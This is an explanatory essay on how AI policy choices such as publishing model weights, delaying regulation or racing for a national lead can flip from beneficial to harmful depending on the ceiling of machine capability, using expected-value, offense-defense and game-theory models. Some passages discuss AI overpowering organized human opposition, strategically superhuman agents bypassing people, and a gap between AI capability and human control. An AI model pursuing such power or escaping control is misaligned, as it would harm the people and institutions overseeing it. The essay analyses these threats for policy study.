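# AI choices whose value reverses with the limits of machine capability

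## What a capability ceiling is and why strategy depends on it

Some decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) turn out well if the technology levels off and badly if it goes far beyond human ability, or the other way round. One example is publishing the weights of a strong model, which are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back. If AI never becomes more than a very good tool, publication gives researchers and small firms something useful and does little harm, since the police, banks and software companies can respond to criminal misuse with similar tools. If a model can instead enable its user to overpower everybody else, publication permanently gives that power to anyone who wants it.

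The *capability ceiling* is the level at which further gains in AI stop adding much practical power. The ceiling may come from physical limits (energy, chips, the time an experiment takes), computational limits (some problems stay hard for any solver), a shortage of data, or social limits (laws, institutions, people who refuse to cooperate). In a *bounded world*, AI may beat people at many tasks but never gives its holder enough power to overcome organized human opposition. In an *unbounded world*, AI can exceed human ability by enough to overcome that opposition.

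The world is bounded if the ceiling on machine capability, C, is below R, the power needed to overcome organized human opposition, and unbounded if C is above R. Capability is still finite in an unbounded world, because chips give off heat and signals travel no faster than light. But once C is above R, it makes no difference to strategy whether C is twice as high or a million times. R rises when defenders use AI themselves, so a system that could defeat the institutions of 2026 might fail against better-equipped ones.

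Some writers who expect a low ceiling argue that policies designed for superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) could do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary, if powerful, technology. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) gives the example of requiring companies to get a government licence before they train an advanced model, which would shut out small firms and open-source developers for very little benefit. If AI capability has no ceiling, the same rule might be a small sacrifice for protection against a much greater harm.

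Expert opinion splits along much the same line. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts it into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first builder of superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The extinction doctrine holds that nobody keeps control of superintelligence. The replacement doctrine holds that AI takes over much human work but leaves states and economies standing. Dominance and extinction both assume an unbounded world and differ on whether the operators stay in charge, while replacement describes a bounded world.

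### Test scores, usefulness and power

Much of the argument about ceilings is confused because people have different quantities in mind: how well a model does on tests, how useful it is in the economy, and how much power it gives over opponents.

An AI system's test scores can differ greatly from its usefulness in a job, because a job includes more than the tasks people can list and score. In radiology, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, adds that this growth does not seem to come from any identified task at which radiologists still outperform AI.

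Power over opponents is different again, because opponents react. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes measuring it against the best groups of humans, and calls an agent "strategically superhuman" if it is better than they are at real-world strategic action. This takes the skills of good generals, statesmen and chief executives, such as predicting what people will do, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while plans change. An AI system could have these skills and still be bad at many other things. For example, it wouldn't need to be able to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand if it could pay someone else to do it.

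Readers of the essay objected that an agent on a laptop with no money is no threat to anyone, and that people with their own AI tools might stay ahead. The author accepts that resources are part of strategic ability and that the human standard will move, but expects AI systems to get most of the aids that people get. They disagree about how fast R rises compared with what AI can do, and this concerns the ceiling that matters for every choice in the following chapters. A ceiling on test scores or economic usefulness matters only to the extent that it limits power.

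### The case for a low ceiling

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Kapoor argue that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the systems, so improving a system's design cannot remove them. They do not claim that AI progress will stop. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their reply to critics, describes the many steps between capability and effect. Developers have to turn a model into a product, users have to learn it, and organizations and laws have to change around it, which often takes collective action. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everybody can see the drawbacks. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said the large effects would take decades, not months or years.

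Two of their predictions bear directly on power. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, does not reward enormous amounts of calculation, because much of the error comes from events that nobody could have foreseen from the available data, and a good team with modest tools already gets close to the limit. They also argue that human ability comes from tools, including AI, and is not fixed by biology, so better AI also makes the people it is compared with more capable.

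Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that evolution never selected humans for forecasting scores, so there is little reason to think they are near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this misses their point about tools.

The argument from slow adoption is strong on wages and growth but much weaker on power. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. For misuse, they rely instead on the claim that society can build enough resilience to keep the balance between attack and defence tolerable. The case for a low ceiling on power therefore has to rest on human opponents being hard to predict and persuade, on physical bottlenecks such as chips and energy, and on defenders doing their work.

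### The case for a high ceiling

Software has advantages that no human group has. A developer can make as many copies of a trained model as there are chips to run them, and each copy starts with the original's full skill and works at machine speed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, demonstrated this in November 2026. The company said, as reported by the Israeli news site ynet (2026), that an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a new operating system, and the model ran more than a thousand agents in parallel for eight days and produced a prototype that starts on a laptop.

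Such accounts need some care. Google made a similar claim in May, saying the work took a "single prompt" and $916. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that toy operating systems are common coursework with public code to copy from, and that Google had released neither the agents' code nor the logs. Still, the number of AI copies matters for power in a way it does not for a single exam. Even if no one copy can outthink a competent general staff, a very large number working together might.

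Amadori and colleagues explain that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the supply of human researchers no longer limits the pace of progress, and shortages of computing power may also ease if AI speeds up the design of better chips. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects this loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and eventually produce models that make any estimate of what AI cannot do irrelevant.

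Whether the loop runs away depends on its returns. In the simplest version, one unit of improvement speeds up research enough to yield r further units, those yield r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), which is finite; if r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit until something outside the loop stops it. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. If we read this as an r of 0.1 to 0.2, the loop would add only 11 to 25 per cent to the progress people make anyway. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

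Narayanan and Kapoor think that the outside bottlenecks would remain even with a strong loop. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, correctly identifies the central disagreement as whether a more capable model is more or less automatically a more powerful one. The best reply from the high-ceiling side is that many of the outside limits consist of people, whom an agent good enough at strategy can hire, persuade or bypass.

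### The evidence of 2026

Test scores rose very fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best AI score of 0.50% at its release in March 2026. According to the Foundation's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The fair comparison with the March score is 62.7%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer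 separate strong models.

Evidence on AI-led research is more mixed. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the figure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* listed their essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

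The pace of progress inside Anthropic was the figure that changed most during the autumn. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of that pace, defined as two years of baseline progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part. In its August risk report, Anthropic found acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had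 judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Citing Anthropic for the view that the pace has not doubled is therefore out of date, but a sustained doubling is so far more a forecast than a measurement.

METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) lists the estimate's weak points: it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and relies on tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck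 for the coming year. But outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, cites sceptics who suspect that spending on computing power explains the growth, but METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute does not.

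One detail of the METR study supports both camps. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and that model was new. Even so, the gap between 12 and 1.9 is what one would expect if bottlenecks kept most of a gain in individual output from becoming progress, even in a company with every reason to remove them. The high-ceiling side can answer that 1.9 is already a large gain. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, reports that by 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was writing that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

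These results do rule out some low ceilings. O'Shaughnessy wrote in 2023 that AI systems at the time could not cope with unfamiliar events, and that the field might need fundamental breakthroughs that might never come. Whether or not the advances since then count as such breakthroughs, the limit cannot be at unfamiliar puzzles or hard mathematics. Bounded worlds in which the models' reasoning reaches its limit early are now very unlikely.

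But a bounded world whose limits are social or physical would produce the same scores as an unbounded one, so the scores cannot show which world we are in. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this applies to their own view. They write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it, and that a disappointing model should not make anyone less sceptical. This is consistent, but it means that the usual news about AI can hardly ever count against their view. The pace of research is similarly weak evidence of how high the ceiling is, because it mainly affects how soon AI reaches it. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* allows, though it considers this implausible, that AI could improve itself very quickly and still fall short at strategy, because a fast research loop would have to learn about people mostly without dealing with them.

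Better evidence would come from contests against people who are trying to win and have AI tools too. The two predictions about forecasting and persuasion come closest to that. If trained human teams clearly lost at either, that would be stronger evidence of AI's power over opponents than another saturated test.

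## How a ceiling turns a benefit into a harm

A choice about AI usually does good or harm through several routes, or *channels*, and their effects do not all grow at the same rate as AI becomes more capable. The value of the choice is the total effect of its channels, measured against the *baseline*, which is what would happen if nobody made the choice.

Suppose that AI levels off at a ceiling C, and that a choice has one benefit, equal to 4C, and one harm, equal to C². Its value is then 4C − C². With a ceiling of 1 the choice is worth +3, with a ceiling of 4 the benefit and harm cancel out, and with a ceiling of 10 the value is −60. The harm exists at every ceiling but is smaller than the benefit when the ceiling is below 4. This is a *sign reversal*, which means that the choice is better than its alternative under one ceiling and worse under another. A higher ceiling can also turn a harmful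 choice into a beneficial one. Preparations for superintelligence cost money under any ceiling and may be worth it only if superintelligence arrives.

If the harm were only C/2, the value would be 3.5C, and the choice would beat the baseline wherever AI levelled off. A higher ceiling would make the value larger but wouldn't change its sign. The size matters when someone has to divide a budget between good projects. But showing that more is at stake in an unbounded world isn't enough to show a reversal, which requires one channel to overtake another.

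A ceiling can also weaken one effect of a change without weakening another. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) studies what happens as better chips and algorithms make training cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level (the access effect) and lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). The performance effect keeps the leaders ahead. A ceiling weakens it but not the access effect, so the other developers catch up.

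Suppose the leader is at 60 points, a follower is at 40, and both gain 10 points a year. Without a ceiling, the leader is still 20 points ahead after three years. With a ceiling at 70, the leader stops after one year and the follower catches up after three. A plan might give a responsible developer a lead so that it can find and repair software flaws before weaker models exploit them. A low ceiling removes the lead and most of its benefit, but the developer doesn't recover what it gave up to get the lead. The developer may keep some advantage if it has more chips, because it can run more copies of an equally good model.

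### Crucial considerations

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) uses the term *crucial consideration* for an idea or fact that would overturn a plan rather than just adjust it. He compares finding one to a hiker working out how much water to carry and then noticing that the compass needle has come loose, which means the route was based on a meaningless reading.

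One of Bostrom's examples is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction. Somebody will almost certainly develop it anyway, and it is better if responsible people get there first, so we should fund it. If responsible people are already ahead, however, more money only shortens the time left to prepare for the dangers. But perhaps nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer to finish, which leaves more time. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason to think the last one is final.

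Some of these steps add a channel, as the weapons do. Others correct the baseline, since refusing to fund the technology does not prevent it if somebody else will develop it anyway. The height of the ceiling on AI is a different kind of crucial consideration. It determines how large the effect through each channel becomes, so it can change whether a plan is good or bad even when everybody agrees on the baseline and the list of channels.

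### The break-even probability

Let V_L be the value of a choice in the bounded world and V_H its value in the unbounded world, both measured against the baseline. If p is the probability that the world is unbounded, the expected value of the choice is (1 − p)V_L + pV_H. When V_L and V_H have opposite signs, this is zero at

p* = |V_L| / (|V_L| + |V_H|).

This is the *break-even probability*. Below it, the bounded world decides whether the choice is worth making, and above it the unbounded world does.

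A choice worth V_L = +1 in a bounded world and V_H = −9 in an unbounded one has a break-even probability of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. If the probability of an unbounded world is p = 0.3, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so the choice is bad even though it has a 70% chance of doing good. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the two values. It is 0.5 if the harm in the unbounded world is as large as the benefit in the bounded one, and 0.01 if the harm is 99 times as large. Two people can agree that an unbounded world is unlikely and still disagree about the choice if they disagree about how much harm it would do there.

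Medical decision theory uses the same formula for when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Under the classic model, described in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat the patient once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. In the AI example, an unbounded world corresponds to the disease, and turning the choice down corresponds to the treatment. Turning it down saves 9 if the world is unbounded and loses 1 if it is not, so the threshold is again 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10.

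Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula fails when doctors define the disease by the outcome the treatment is supposed to prevent. With recurrent blood clots, the new clot is both the diagnosis and the harm, so the calculation counts it twice. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by defining "unbounded world" as "the world in which AI causes a disaster", which counts the disaster in both p and V_H.

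Defining the two worlds by capability avoids most of this problem, but not all of it. R, the power needed to overcome organized human opposition, rises when defenders get better tools, so a choice that equips defenders can change p. The simplest remedy is to fix R at its baseline level and count any improvement in defence as part of the choice's value.

### When the sign in the unbounded world is unknown

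The break-even formula assumes that we know whether the choice helps or hurts in an unbounded world. Often we don't. Suppose that a choice is worth +1 in the bounded world, and that in the unbounded world it is worth +100 with probability q and −100 otherwise. V_H is then 100q − 100(1 − q), or 100(2q − 1). With p = 0.3, the expected value is

0.7 + 30(2q − 1),

which is zero at q ≈ 0.488.

If q is exactly 0.5, the two possibilities in the unbounded world cancel out, leaving the 0.7 from the bounded world. If q is 0.45, the expected value is −2.3, and if q is 0.55, it is +3.7. A fall in q from 0.5 to 0.488, little more than one percentage point, cancels the bounded world's contribution. Learning more about the bounded world hardly helps, because even if the benefit there turned out to be twice as large, the expected value would still reach zero at a q of 0.477. But nobody can estimate to within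 a percentage point how likely an action is to improve rather than worsen a world with superintelligence in it.

The sure gain in the bounded world justifies the choice regardless of q only if p, the probability of the unbounded world, is very small. With a possible loss of 100 and a sure gain of 1, p must be below 1/101, or about 1%. Someone who puts p at one in a thousand can therefore ignore q, but at 10% the expected value is negative for any q below 0.455.

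The figure of 100 measures the difference the choice makes in the unbounded world, which can be far smaller than the total at stake there. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 and the choice changes its probability by one percentage point, the choice gains or loses 100. If it changes the probability by a hundredth of a percentage point, it gains or loses 1, no more than the gain in the bounded world. For small everyday choices, the bounded world may therefore count for as much as the unbounded one. But the effects in both worlds can also shrink together, and then q matters as much as before. Bostrom gives the example of a secretary who sets up a mailing list for a computer science department. The list saves everybody a little time, but its main effect might be to bring advanced AI slightly closer, and he thinks this could make it harmful on balance.

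Bostrom also advises people to change their estimates less than a new argument seems to justify, because other crucial considerations will probably follow. In the example, an argument that seems to raise q from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the expected value from 0.7 to 6.7. If later arguments are likely to undo most of that rise, it is more sensible to raise q only to 0.52, which gives an expected value of 1.9. His other advice is to avoid acting hastily, especially in ways that nobody can undo. Some decision rules that do not use expected value give more weight to such caution.

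### Testing a claimed reversal

It is easy to claim that a choice changes sign with the ceiling, because a high ceiling tends to come to mind together with other things, such as very fast progress. The following test separates them:

1. Name the baseline.
2. List the channels, including those that work through other people's reactions.
3. Ask how each channel grows with capability.
4. Check whether the ceiling does the work, or another variable that often goes with it.

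A government might wait to regulate AI until it has seen real harm. The claimed reversal is that waiting, compared with adopting rules now, is wise if machine capability has a limit and disastrous if it does not. But if the government could not enforce those rules, waiting loses little in either case, and there may be no reversal to explain.

Waiting to regulate AI has at least three effects: the government learns more and so writes better rules, firms can experiment freely in the meantime, and AI does some damage before the rules arrive. The value of better information probably levels off, since at some point officials know enough to write a good rule. The value of free experimentation grows as AI becomes more useful, but it can level off too. Pilz and colleagues note that software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress there is insignificant.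 The damage stays repairable as long as C is below R. Once C is above R, there may be nobody left who can impose a rule, so it seems so far that waiting does turn from a benefit into a harm.

The fourth step is where it runs into trouble, because waiting is dangerous only if AI passes R before the government has reacted. The values in this table are invented to show how speed and ceiling combine:

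| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded world | +2 | +1 |
| Unbounded world | +1 | −20 |

If progress is slow, waiting is good whether the ceiling is high or low, because the government sees the warning signs in time. If progress is fast, waiting is good when the ceiling is low but harmful when it is high. Evidence about speed therefore matters as much for this choice as evidence about the ceiling.

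Speed and ceiling are easy to confuse because the usual terms combine them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses Bostrom's definition of "takeoff" as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is decades to centuries if slow and minutes to days if fast. This definition assumes that the ceiling is high enough for superintelligence. *Definitions for Conditions*, a list of scenario definitions, treats capability and takeoff speed as separate dimensions, yet describes its highest capability level as a "hard takeoff". The forecasting study also separates the speed of progress from the speed at which AI spreads through the economy. If AI advances quickly in the laboratories but spreads slowly, outsiders see few warning signs, and a government that waits for visible harm could act too late.

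The difficulty of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, can also be mistaken for the ceiling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). If control keeps pace with capability, a high ceiling does not produce this gap, and a choice that relies on controlling powerful systems can remain good in an unbounded world. The paper also notes that limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions, so some of the harm can occur in a bounded world. The formula is a conceptual aid rather than a measurement, since neither quantity has an agreed scale, and the paper adds that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate.

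The balance between attack and defence can also change whether a choice is beneficial or harmful, even when the ceiling stays the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI tools built for defence may also help attackers, and may shift the balance in ways that are hard to predict. A program that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it. In biosecurity, the report cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Funding the same kind of tool could therefore be good in software and bad in biology, even if AI became equally capable in both.

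The size of the lead needs different treatment because a ceiling can shrink it. If the lead would have lasted under a higher ceiling, its shrinking is part of how the ceiling works, not a rival explanation. Sometimes a lead survives even a low ceiling on performance. Pilz and colleagues mention developers that build their models into products that customers find hard to leave, and markets such as trading, where even a tiny advantage can win most of the reward.

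### A middle ceiling can reverse the sign twice

A choice can be good under a low ceiling, bad under a middle one and good again under a high one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a model of software security with this shape. A system has N flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, with efforts A and D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which are called zero days. Their expected number is

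min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

If the system has 10 flaws and each side finds x of them, the expected number of zero days is x(10 − x)/10. It is 0.9 when each side finds one flaw, rises to 2.5 when each finds five, and falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, which helps the attacker. Later the defender has found nearly all of them, so the attacker has little left to exploit. The same pattern appears in the paper's model of ground invasions, where an attacker can concentrate on the gaps in a thin line until the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front.

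Now suppose that someone considers publishing an AI tool that lets each side find x flaws, and that without the tool neither side would find any. Let the tool's other uses be worth 2 and each zero day cost 1. The value of publishing is 2 − x(10 − x)/10:

| Flaws the tool can find at its ceiling | Expected zero days | Value of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +1.1 |

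The sign changes at x ≈ 2.8 and again at x ≈ 7.2. Both reversals disappear if the baseline is that each side already finds five flaws without the tool. There are then 2.5 zero days to begin with, and any tool that helps both sides find more flaws reduces that number.

The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides used the same tool, they would probably find many of the same flaws, and the paper that presents the model shows that this overlap favours the defender. The model also assumes that the defender makes an effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that many results about growing investment in security depend on companies actually investing, and a company that does nothing gets no benefit from a good tool.

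Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). It produced working attacks 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. The improvements that made the model better at exploiting flaws also made it better at repairing them. The researchers expect defenders to gain more in the long run, but say attackers could gain more in the short run if developers release such models carelessly. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it, and over 99% of the flaws the researchers had found were still unrepaired at the time.

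Their forecast, however, describes change over time, while the model's curve describes the effect of capability. If AI stopped improving, defenders could keep repairing old software with the tools they had, and the harm of a middle ceiling might fade over some years. The harm would last only if programmers introduced new flaws as fast as defenders removed old ones.

Conflict between states may also be worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage. According to the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because attack is difficult and small armies are enough to deter it. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. In between, states need large armies to deter each other, and any wars are large.

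If the worst case lies in the middle, a single value for the bounded world can be misleading. Suppose the bounded world includes two equally likely ceilings for the tool, one flaw and five flaws. V_L is then the average of +1.1 and −0.5, or +0.3, so the break-even formula treats publication as good throughout the bounded world, even though it is bad in half the cases. A choice like this requires splitting the bounded world into a low and a middle case, each with its own probability and value.

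## Racing for a national lead: what the game models show

A government that races speeds up its country's AI development to be first and accepts some loss of safety. Whether racing benefits it depends on what its rival does, and the rival faces the same question. Game theorists, who study such decisions mathematically, look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. The models of the AI race have no variable for the capability ceiling, so a ceiling can be represented only through other variables, such as the prize for winning or the risk of a disaster.

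### Cutting safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race among n teams to build the first AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

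A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that slightly lowers its safety level, s, is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams. If μ/(en) is above 1, teams choose total safety. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there is more enmity or when there are more teams. They take more when μ is large, because skill then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

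Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

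The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities, because they can judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race is dangerous.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources toward speed. But Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against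 four others than against one.

Since a win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, e is the loss from a rival's win as a share of the loss from a disaster. A low ceiling on machine capability lowers e by making a rival's win less harmful. A high ceiling can also lower e, if it makes a disaster so much worse that losing the race is minor by comparison. Distinguishing these cases requires a model with separate values for the prize and the disaster.

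### Two countries and a shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, at the same time as the other, between caution and racing. Exactly one of them gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B.

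If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5. If anybody races, both countries also pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
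| Racing | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Subtracting the upper row from the lower one gives the gain from racing. The gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c against a cautious rival and (0.5 − x)(A − B) against a racing rival, because a racing rival has already imposed the cost c on both countries. The gain against a racing rival is positive whenever A is larger than B, so racing is the best reply to a racer in this model, however large the shared cost is.

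If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, although each would be better off by c if neither did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after two suspects who each gain by betraying the other but would both do better if they kept silent. If c is larger, the game is a *coordination game*. Mutual caution is stable because neither country gains by racing alone, but mutual racing is also stable.

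Abraham and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones here are invented, with x = 0.3 throughout. If A = 12, B = 10 and c = 0.1, the advantage of racing is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is more than c. Both countries race and get 10.9 each, but they would each get 11 if both were cautious. If A = 100, B = 1 and c = 5, the advantage is 0.2 × 99 = 19.8. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, and each country gets 45.5 instead of the 50.5 it would get if both were cautious.

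With c = 50, mutual caution becomes stable and gives each country a payoff of 50.5, while mutual racing gives each 0.5. But a country that stays cautious while its rival races gets −19.3, so if both are racing, neither gains by stopping on its own.

The small prize with c = 0.1 and the large prize with c = 5 lead to the same game because the cost is about 5% of A − B in both. Racing is the better choice against any rival while the cost is below 20% of A − B, so a higher ceiling changes the decision only if it raises the cost faster than the prize.

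Suppose that the small prize represents a bounded world and the large one an unbounded world. The value of racing, measured against caution, then depends heavily on the baseline, which here means what the rival would do:

| | A = 12, B = 10, c = 0.1 | A = 100, B = 1, c = 5 | A = 100, B = 1, c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival races anyway | +0.4 | +19.8 | +19.8 |
| Rival stays cautious anyway | +0.3 | +14.8 | −30.2 |
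| Rival races only if this country does | −0.1 | −5 | −50 |

The value of racing changes sign between the two worlds only when the rival stays cautious whatever the government does and the loss in the unbounded world is 50. The break-even probability of an unbounded world is then 0.3/(0.3 + 30.2), or about 1%, and racing is a mistake at any higher probability. Racing is right in both worlds if the rival will race anyway, and wrong in both if the rival would race only in response. A government therefore needs to know whether its rival will race anyway before it argues about the ceiling on machine capability.

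All these values are for one country. A + B is the same whoever wins, so racing lowers the two countries' combined value by 2c. The model does not include any effect the winner's identity has on the rest of the world.

### When the rival is already racing

People often assume that a large enough catastrophe would frighten both sides into stopping. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. In his model, the country that deploys AGI first pays I to do so. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both countries lose D. The leader's and the follower's expected payoffs are

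leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares leading with following. Let V = 20, π = 0.8, I = 8 and S = 0. If D = 100, leading is worth −12 and following −20, so the country deploys even though it expects a loss. If D = 1,000, the payoffs are −192 and −200, and leading is still better by 8. Tan calls the range of cases in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which widens as D increases.

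A larger potential catastrophe can speed up the race if each country thinks it is more careful than its rival, because each then has more reason to reach AGI first. Suppose a country puts its own chance of safe AGI at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. Its advantage from leading rises from 8 to 18 with D = 100, and to 108 with D = 1,000.

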